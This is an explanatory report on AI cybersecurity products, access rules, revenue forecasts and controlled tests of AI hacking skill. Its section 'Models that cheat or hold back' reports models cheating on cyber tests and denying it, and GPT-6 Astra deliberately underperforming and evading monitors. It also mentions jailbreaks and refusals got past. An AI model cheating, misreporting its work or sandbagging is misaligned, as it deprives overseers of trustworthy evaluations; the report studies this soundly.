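| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, checking vulnerabilities | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same, with fewer blocks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems | The same, with the fewest blocks |
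| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work much like that under Defense Access | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not the newest |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Freelancers can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic asks them for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small physical device that proves who is logging in).

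### What a head start is worth

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find a flaw that older models miss in the software of a drip pump. If the pump's maker gets the model in April and criminals get an equally good one in October, the maker has six months to write a patch and get hospitals to install it. If everyone gets the model in April, criminals can start looking for the flaw immediately.

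This argument depends on defenders making good use of the time before the skill spreads. Anthropic never claimed that it could keep the skill secret for good, and in June it said that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking skills were "around the corner". Defenders' results so far are mixed. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but conceded that the reduction in risk was not yet sufficient.

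People may also get around the restrictions, as an unauthorised group reportedly did with Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of attacks, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. It therefore keeps customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse that the filters miss. These measures probably delay attackers by months rather than years, but that could still greatly help a defender who can patch quickly.

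### Who gets left out

Restricting access also gives the AI companies power over the security industry. In the June article that called them "kingmakers", Axios argued that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A penetration-testing firm outside the group of about 30 that had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber at the time might have lost customers to a firm inside it with equally good staff.

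OpenAI puts "democratizing cyber defense" first among the five pillars of its action plan. The wider rules introduced since then partly answer the objection, which the slogan alone does not. Many small testing firms could now qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, which is open to a small firm that has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can show some evidence of recent work.

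Still, the companies have wide discretion. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which large, well-known firms will find easier to meet. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that it thinks breaks its rules. Both companies also sell security tools, so they sometimes vet their own competitors. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run large projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, which would answer the objection better than adding more partners.

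In August several users complained on OpenAI's forum that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. One wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that this happened a day after the welcome email arrived. Another suspected a fault in OpenAI's verification records. A third wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that OpenAI had confirmed a technical fault and advised them to reapply, but that the new application had failed. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval.

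OpenAI says people can lose approval if they switch off the required account security or have no suitable hardware key, and that they can usually fix the problem and verify their identity again. This doesn't easily explain the August cases, because existing users had until 1 October to get a key. The forum posts don't show how many people lost access, and they point to a technical failure rather than a policy against any country. For a freelancer in the middle of a job, the lack of an effective appeal may matter more than why access was lost.

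The US government, rather than either company, was responsible for the clearest case of exclusion by nationality. Its June order lasted less than three weeks, but some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. A German hospital that relied on the model to investigate break-ins would have lost it overnight, with no say in the decision. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process for this set out in law. Such a process might make shutdowns more predictable, although foreign users would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

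### Models that anyone can download

Neither company can vet the users of an open-weight model, so a criminal turned down for Daybreak Red could download one instead. The essay on Bruce Schneier's blog makes this objection, and Anthropic's own test in June gives it some support. One of the models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes models for download.

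Those were fairly simple flaws, however, and Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It can still make sense to restrict a model that finds much harder flaws, even if an open-weight model finds the easy ones. Schneier's objection is therefore strongest against old restrictions. Once attackers can download a model as good as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's refusals do little to stop them but still hinder a hospital that has not been approved.

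So it makes sense to relax the rules for each model as downloadable models catch up with it, and to keep the strictest checks for the newest models. Daybreak Blue already works roughly like this, since it reduces refusals on GPT-5.5 but not on Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

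## What filings, forecasts and share prices say about the money

The rules on who may use the strongest models also limit how many customers OpenAI and Anthropic can sell them to. Even so, executives and analysts expect security to bring in a great deal of money, perhaps as soon as 2027, though there is much less evidence of what it brings in now.

Anthropic's stock-market filing is the most reliable financial source because investors can sue the company if it misleads them there. Forecasts from OpenAI's executives and the research firm SemiAnalysis are less reliable because they concern money not yet earned. The share prices of older security firms are exact, but they reflect investors' opinions about many things besides AI.

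### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, called Form S-1, that describes its business, accounts and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed on 26 October, and its shares rose from $83 at the initial sale to $106.45 at the close on 30 November, Faisal reported.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, but much more about facts, such as the revenue of a finished quarter, than about hopes. It would be hard, for example, to prove in court that Anthropic was wrong to call cybersecurity a near-term opportunity.

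Anthropic also cautions in the filing that its models' ability to find weaknesses can help people exploit them, according to EconoTimes. This is partly a commercial risk for investors, because Anthropic might face lawsuits or new restrictions if criminals used Claude in a large theft. The US government's order in June had already shown how quickly a security product can become unavailable. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported a broader warning that the models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

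Anthropic's SEC filing spends 90 pages on risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A company has good reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors can't easily complain later about a danger it disclosed. A risk's inclusion in the filing is therefore weak evidence that it is likely.

At least one of the problems Anthropic discusses may already be costing it money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the AI industry, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for a difficult third quarter. Anthropic keeps customers' data partly to catch hackers, which makes the model safer to sell but also seems to put off some buyers.

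Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Those figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, so quarterly revenue more than tripled in half a year.

None of these totals breaks out security revenue, and neither does EconoTimes's account of the filing. Such a figure would be hard to define. If a bank scans its code with Claude Security and then has Claude Code write the patches, the scan is clearly security revenue. The patches could count as security or programming, and the Enterprise plan required before buying the scanner could count as neither. Anthropic could honestly report a small number or a much larger one, depending on how it classified these sales.

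### What OpenAI's executives expect

Friar forecast a "huge business" within two years but gave no figure, so it will be difficult to judge in 2028 whether the forecast was right. Sales of $2.5 billion a year would be huge for most software companies but would add only about 7% to the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026.

In November Friar and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and said in an interview that cybersecurity would be a bigger opportunity for the company than coding, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service. This forecast is easier to test, at least for OpenAI, but outsiders would need to know what the company earns from each business.

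Both executives have strong incentives to be optimistic. OpenAI has told investors that it expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, Faisal reported. That target gives its finance chief a strong incentive to point to a large new market.

Friar has also used security as an argument against cheaper competitors. She told an Irish government summit in October that companies using cheap Chinese models were taking a security risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*). That may be true, but OpenAI stands to gain if customers believe it. Constantin also noted that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian agencies.

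OpenAI's actions are more informative than its executives' predictions. It has trained special models for its Daybreak products and promised $1 billion in support to defenders. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* describes a push by the company's president, and people who have spoken with Brockman told reporters that he is very enthusiastic about the field. OpenAI will therefore very likely try hard to build a large security business. Whether customers will pay enough to support that business depends on their budgets, which OpenAI's executives know less about than their own plans.

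### Where the $50 billion comes from

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), an article SemiAnalysis published on 30 November, predicted that AI labs would earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027. The introduction gives this figure without a calculation. For the reasoning, the article refers to notes that SemiAnalysis sent to paying subscribers on 18 and 19 November, and to a financial model that the firm also sells.

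The main evidence cited comes from the labs' investor-relations teams, who told SemiAnalysis that the labs had "multiple 8 and 9 figure deals" with companies in the Fortune 500 and Global 2000, lists of the largest companies in the US and the world. An eight-figure deal is worth at least $10 million and a nine-figure deal at least $100 million.

The deals probably exist. Investor-relations staff want investors to think well of their company, but inventing contracts would be a considerable risk. It is much less clear how the deals support a forecast of $50 billion. If "multiple" means 20 deals worth $100 million each, the total is $2 billion, or 4% of the forecast. The labs may also have quoted the full value of multi-year contracts. A $90 million contract over three years brings in only $30 million in 2027.

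It is also somewhat unclear whether the forecast refers to revenue earned during a year or the yearly rate of sales reached by its end. Nanos and colleagues expect security to drive the labs' next stretch of growth in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of continuing sales at their current rate. If a lab's security sales rose steadily from nothing in January to a yearly rate of $50 billion in December, it would earn only about $25 billion during the year. To earn $50 billion that year, it would have to reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by December.

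SemiAnalysis' forecasts also change quickly. On 17 November EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that the firm had lowered its forecast for AI chip spending, partly because the leading labs were adding revenue more slowly. Both forecasts can be right, since a boom in security might make up for slower growth elsewhere. Still, the firm had just become less confident about the same companies' sales, which is a reason for caution in planning around the $50 billion.

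### Checking the number

In 2025 The Economist reported that Gartner, another research firm, expected companies to spend $240 billion on cybersecurity in 2026, a quarter more than in 2024. Gartner made that projection before Anthropic announced Mythos, so actual spending may well be higher. The table compares the $50 billion with Gartner's projection and with the labs' own revenue.

| Compared with | Amount | $50 billion as a share of it |
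|---|---|---|
| Projected corporate security spending in 2026 | $240 billion | 21% |
| Projected growth in that spending from 2024 to 2026 | $48 billion | 104% |
| OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 | $35 billion | 143% |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | $67 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI's revenue target for 2027 | $105 billion | 48% |

The forecast implies that the leading AI labs together, which had barely entered the cybersecurity industry at the start of 2026, would take in as much from security in 2027 as the whole industry was expected to add in two years. But OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to only about $102 billion, and security would have to add nearly half that amount.

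The comparison with Gartner's figure is imperfect because Gartner counts what customers spend on security, while the $50 billion is revenue for the labs. If a hospital pays CrowdStrike $100 for a service and CrowdStrike pays OpenAI $20 for the model behind it, Gartner would count $100 in spending, but OpenAI would receive only $20 in revenue. If the labs sell mostly through partners, customers would have to spend considerably more than $50 billion for the labs to take in that much.

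The labs could reach $50 billion if all of the Fortune 500 paid them an average of $100 million, or if all of the Global 2000 paid an average of $25 million. At the prices Forrester listed, a company that scanned 500 repositories a week would pay a little under $10 million a year. The labs would need more than 5,000 customers scanning that much, and many large companies have far less code than that.

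### What would have to happen

Customers' security budgets would have to grow much faster than they have been. Gartner's projection implies growth of about 12% a year, which would bring spending to $268 billion in 2027, $28 billion more than in 2026. Even if the labs received all of that increase, they would still need $22 billion from elsewhere. They could take it from older security firms and hired testers, or from budgets that Gartner doesn't count as security, such as software development.

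There is a decent case for a sudden jump. Companies usually set their budgets in the autumn, so most had fixed their plans for 2026 before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Nanos and colleagues point out that 2027 will be the first year for which companies can plan with Mythos in mind. The Information reported that surveyed companies already intend to spend more on AI that finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so an AI lab could conceivably meet a forecast that would be absurd for an ordinary software company.

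Part of the case depends on fear that AI will break RSA, a method computers use to check that a website or software update is genuine. Nanos and colleagues describe rumours that this is about to happen. If it did, companies would have to replace RSA everywhere in a hurry, and they would probably pay AI labs to help. But Faisal reported that no lab had announced such a breakthrough. Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical shortcut against the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards, which the 21 cryptographers who reviewed it considered far from practical. Any part of the $50 billion that depends on an emergency replacement of encryption is therefore speculative.

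Prices would also have to hold up, but competitors may offer the same work for less. A company might use a downloadable model for routine scans and save the expensive one for its most important code. Friar's warning about Chinese models suggests that OpenAI takes this competition seriously.

Finally, Nanos and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the expected security revenue "purely incremental", meaning that the labs would earn it on top of everything else. Programmers already ask Codex and Claude Code to look for bugs, and a company with a fixed AI budget may pay for a security scanner by cutting back on other uses of AI. The labs could then report large security sales while their total revenue rose by much less.

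If SemiAnalysis counts every token that a company uses to repair, test or replace insecure software, some of the labs' existing programming revenue might qualify, which would make $50 billion easier to reach. For the security products that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell, a few billion dollars in 2027 would fit the reported contracts much better. That could still make security one of the fastest-growing parts of either company.

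### What happened to security shares

Investors in the older security firms should be worried if AI labs are about to take a fifth of the industry's income, and in the spring they seemed to be. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter Return on Security, compares the share prices of 13 large security companies with the dates of AI labs' announcements. In mid-April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, investors sold security shares, erasing nearly $30 billion of market value. At their lowest point, the 13 shares were down 25.6% from 2 January.

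The 13 stocks then recovered. By the end of September they were up 74.0% for the year, compared with 11.6% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2 November their gain for the year had slipped to 64.4%, and the index's to 10.0%. Someone who bought all 13 at the April low would have more than doubled their money in under seven months.

Privette thinks that investors misunderstood the technology in April, when they assumed that a company able to find flaws could replace the security industry. They later noticed that customers still had to approve a repair, install it and check that it worked, often across thousands of machines. The labs' announcements of more and more vulnerabilities also made customers more anxious to buy protection, and AI was producing a lot of new software that needed protecting.

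This explanation is plausible and fits what the scanners can and can't do, but the share prices don't prove it. Privette acknowledges that the dates show timing, not causation. The 13 shares had already fallen 19.8% by the end of March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, so most of the drop came before the event said to have caused it. Earlier AI news may have contributed, but so may interest rates, disappointing results or a general fall in software shares.

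The recovery is similarly hard to attribute to AI, because security shares had been doing well before anyone sold a Mythos scan. The Economist reported in 2025 that an index of them had risen by a quarter in a year, and that Palo Alto Networks had nearly doubled its operating profit. The 2026 recovery may partly have been a return to that trend after a bad winter. And if a fall after an AI announcement is taken as evidence that investors fear the labs, and a rise as evidence that they expect more demand, no price movement could count against the theory that AI news moves these shares.

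A better test would compare the share prices of different kinds of security firm on the same day. If shares in vulnerability-scanner companies, such as Qualys and Tenable, fell sharply after each new release while shares in firewall companies did not, AI would be a much more convincing explanation than general market sentiment.

Privette's index starts with an equal number of shares in each company, so a company with a $400 share counts for four times as much as one with a $100 share. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large firms that work closely with the AI labs, did extremely well and contributed 47.4 percentage points of the index's 64% gain. The other eleven companies did more modestly as a group, contributing 17 points together. The 64% gain is therefore a poor measure of how a typical security firm fared.

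### CrowdStrike as customer, partner and rival

These companies are difficult to sort into winners and losers. CrowdStrike, for example, is a Glasswing partner and also builds OpenAI's models into a product. That makes it both a customer of the labs and a way for them to reach other customers, and in September it also became a competitor.

*CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (Riley, 2026) describes SafeMind, a family of models that CrowdStrike made only for security work. One model, Red Tempest, imitates an attacker that uses AI. Another, Blue Solano, applies the measures that CrowdStrike's specialists use to contain real break-ins. CrowdStrike runs the two against each other so that both improve. For example, if Red Tempest found a way from a receptionist's computer to a payroll server, Blue Solano would have to learn to stop it.

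CrowdStrike built the models by further training Nemotron, a family of open models from the chip company Nvidia, on its own data. That data included reports from the small programs on its customers' machines, its analysts' notes on confirmed attacks, and records from 15 years of investigating break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger general models but are unlikely to have comparable records. The records should help most with detection and response, which code scanners barely cover.

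CrowdStrike's figures for SafeMind are impressive but nearly impossible to interpret because, as Riley noted, the company did not name the other models or explain the tests. It reported a 29% higher detection rate than leading general models and open ones, repairs that took a sixth of the time, and a 99% cut in costs. A 29% improvement could mean a rise from 70% to 90% of attacks detected, or from 7% to 9%. The cost figure calls for particular caution, because a specialised model can look much cheaper than a large general one if the test involves only simple tasks.

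Even so, SafeMind gives CrowdStrike some bargaining power. The software that runs its two models can also run other companies' models, so CrowdStrike can send each job to whichever model does it best or most cheaply. CrowdStrike could move part of the work to its own models if OpenAI raised its prices, and fall back on them if a government order cut off its access again. If CrowdStrike leaves, OpenAI can still sell through Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and others. Neither company can dictate terms, which is probably why they still work together.

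The older firms have also been using acquisitions to enter areas where a model that reads code is little help. The Economist reported that Palo Alto Networks agreed in 2025 to pay $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls who can log in to a company's systems. Since so many intruders use stolen passwords, demand for such controls should last even if AI removes most flaws from software. CrowdStrike has reportedly held talks to buy Zscaler, whose service checks the traffic between a company's staff and the internet. The purchase would make CrowdStrike less dependent on the part of the market that OpenAI and Anthropic are entering.

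Nvidia may be in the most comfortable position because it can profit whether the hospital in the earlier example pays an AI company or CrowdStrike. It supplies chips to the AI industry and provided a base for CrowdStrike's own models.

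## What controlled tests show about AI hacking skill

The sales forecasts assume that the models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, which researchers can test. In a controlled test, they build or choose a target, decide in advance what counts as breaking in, and give several models the same task. The best models now do extremely well. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a fairly well-protected simulated company network in all twelve attempts, with no human help. But nobody was defending that network, and there is much less evidence on how the models would do against an active security team.

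Many of the most useful results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It doesn't sell security products, so it has less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to make a model look good.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a string of characters, called the flag, where only a successful hacker can reach it. The flag might be in another customer's record on a small practice website. A model that submits the right string passes. The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed.

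AISI has 96 short tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them by the experience a person would need to complete them. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field.

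No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reported a comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, about level with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. OpenAI's models had improved even faster on the company's own puzzles, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

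These puzzles are becoming less useful for comparing models. All the leading models have solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer show which is better. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) describes the same problem across the field.

Scores also depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI capped some attempts at 2.5 million tokens and others at 50 million, and a model with the higher limit can recover from many more mistakes. A rise in scores from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence of greater skill unless the limits were the same.

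A bigger weakness is that each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. A model that solves the puzzles may still fail to carry out a full intrusion.

### Simulated company networks

To test whole intrusions, researchers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a built-in attack path of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts how many steps a model completes and how many runs reach the end.

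Counting the steps a model completes shows where it gets stuck but not why. AISI acknowledges that a model may stall because it can't do the hacking the next step requires or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI planted no attack route in Zero Energy, its newest range, which simulates an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that blocks suspicious programs (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

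The models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to take control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering the protected form of an administrator's password. AISI gave them the goal but no advice on how to reach it.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: 32 steps, planted route | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
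| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: 7 steps, industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Besides working through known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters for defenders because many of their protections are designed to stop known techniques.

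GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. A better comparison would be the time a skilled human team would need for the same attack.

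Twelve successes in twelve runs is a strong result, but a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would also achieve it in about one of every twenty sets of twelve runs. All twelve runs were also on the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy but don't show that it could break into twelve different companies.

A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy was therefore a better test of spreading through a network than of breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

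Still, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. A model qualifies for that level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models meet the second criterion, because AISI left them to work out the attack themselves.

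Most importantly, AI hacking skill has improved very quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came less than eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. The NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### Real software with real flaws

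Tests on simulated networks don't show whether a model can break software that engineers have spent years protecting. To test that, testers can give the model a known vulnerability in a real program, ask for a working exploit, and run it on the vulnerable version. In tests on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, the top result was making the browser run code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, TechInformed reported.

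Testing a model on a known flaw is convenient because the tester is sure that the flaw exists. But the model may have read about it in training, in which case a success is partly due to memory. For example, a long public write-up of a browser flaw could contain much of the answer.

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the evaluation company Irregular, avoids some of this problem by testing whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

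| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the Hard challenges and every Elite one. So a model that always gets through Zero Energy can fail often against real products. The difficulty labels are also in some doubt, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Challenges that are hard for a human expert may not be hard for a model.

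Irregular also runs longer attack scenarios, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. The average success rate on these rose from 27% to 59%. On Irregular's third suite, a set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the older model had solved all 22 of its medium and hard short tasks at least once. This doesn't mean the older model is better, because a task counts as solved after one success, whether the model succeeds every time or got lucky once, and chance can account for a difference of a couple of tasks when scores are near the maximum.

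### People with and without AI help

The tests so far measure what a model can do alone. In most real attacks, a person chooses the target and decides what to do with the stolen data, so it would be useful to know how much a model adds to that person's abilities, which is often called uplift. For example, researchers could give forty volunteers the same practice network, pick twenty at random to use an AI model, and compare how many in each group break in and how long they take.

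Such a trial could distinguish between two risks that tests of models alone cannot. If novices with AI did nearly as well as experts without it, many more people could become dangerous. If experts gained most, the number of capable attackers might stay about the same, but each could attack more companies.

AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy. It noted that the models could do better with a person steering them, a bigger budget or better supporting software, which is one reason it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". But a novice might steer a model badly, for example by stopping it too early, so the Zero Energy scores are a poor guide to what a novice could do with the same model.

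### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI and Irregular switched off safeguards for these tests, so the scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models describe skills that most customers can't freely use. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so how far these models trail the restricted ones is a rough measure of how much time defenders have.

In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, China's GLM-5.2, came out in June. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer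 ranges than short tasks.

The safeguards in these models did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Claude model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model.

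If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a downloadable model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against extrapolating this way. It measured how far downloadable models trailed models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it had recorded.

The gap may also be wider for the hardest work. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% when government agencies tested it, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it could not take over the browser engine in any of the 41 V8 tasks, while the strongest restricted models did so in about half. The agencies' overall estimate for Kimi K3 is rather uncertain because it relied on a single benchmark.

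Moonshot then tried to make a downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, safer before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Presumably most of the skill came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot would not want to remove.

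The measure may still have been worth taking. It doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more in a long attack. If an attack needed ten steps, each as hard as an average task in that test, and the model had one try at each, its chance of finishing would fall from 37% to 12%. Real attackers can usually retry, so the true effect would be smaller. They could also train a downloaded model on the missing material, which would probably restore some of the ability Moonshot removed.

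### Defenders, clutter and failed attempts

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no staff to read its alerts or cut off a suspicious computer. A test with human attackers gives some idea of what staff can add. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that its hackers had used the same methods against two organisations at once, one in government services and one in water supply. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how one security team noticed the first malicious program and disconnected every affected machine within 20 minutes, in one case within two. At the other organisation, nobody responded, and the hackers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

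GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, so the first team would have had many chances to stop it, but the second would probably have missed it. Yet CISA's hackers eventually took over the Windows network at both organisations. A good security team can slow an intruder considerably, but the test doesn't suggest that just any team would have stopped the models.

Few tests measure whether a model can avoid being noticed. Irregular includes some short tasks on getting past monitoring tools, but these don't involve a person who becomes suspicious and changes the defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper introducing a new set of ranges, lists keeping an attack going under defensive pressure among the abilities existing tests don't measure well enough.

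Zero Energy was also smaller and tidier than a real company's network, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. This could make the test easier than a real attack, because a model has less to search, or harder, because a large network usually offers more mistakes to exploit. CISA's hackers got into one organisation through a web application that still had its default passwords, a weakness that a carefully built range might not contain. On the other hand, AISI had to turn off one Windows protection because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

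The models had no internet access, whereas an attacker's agent could look up documentation or download tools. AISI had tightened its internet controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real people.

Failed attempts cost little in a test range. If each run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, as with GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a success costs about $280, which would hardly deter a criminal. But in a real company, each failure could set off an alarm, lock an account or lead staff to repair the flaw. A 30% success rate is therefore much more useful to someone attacking thousands of companies than to a spy who needs to get into one ministry and may have only one good chance.

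### Models that cheat or hold back

Models can also distort the scores by cheating. AISI checked five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most denied it when asked. For example, if a tester accidentally left a flag in a log file, a model could copy it and score a success without breaking into anything. Testers therefore need to read the records of how a model succeeded.

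Other models may perform below their ability in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI also lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its safety results. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere.

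In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had quietly underperformed on some of OpenAI's own safety research tasks without being told to, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. The finding makes low scores harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the model held back in Irregular's tests.

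Failures are therefore weaker evidence than verified successes. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero on the Elite challenges could mean that they were too hard for it, that it needed more time or that it didn't really try. Its eleven successes on Zero Energy are much stronger evidence of skill, because it had to recover a specific administrator's password data from a network with no planted way in.

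## What AI bug-hunting has found, and who repairs it

AI models have also found far more flaws in software that people use every day than anyone is known to have repaired. Anthropic said in October 2026 that the partners in Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 flaws in about four months. Most are in the partners' own software, where outsiders can't see how many have been fixed. Open-source projects are easier to check, and by November their maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

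### What Glasswing found

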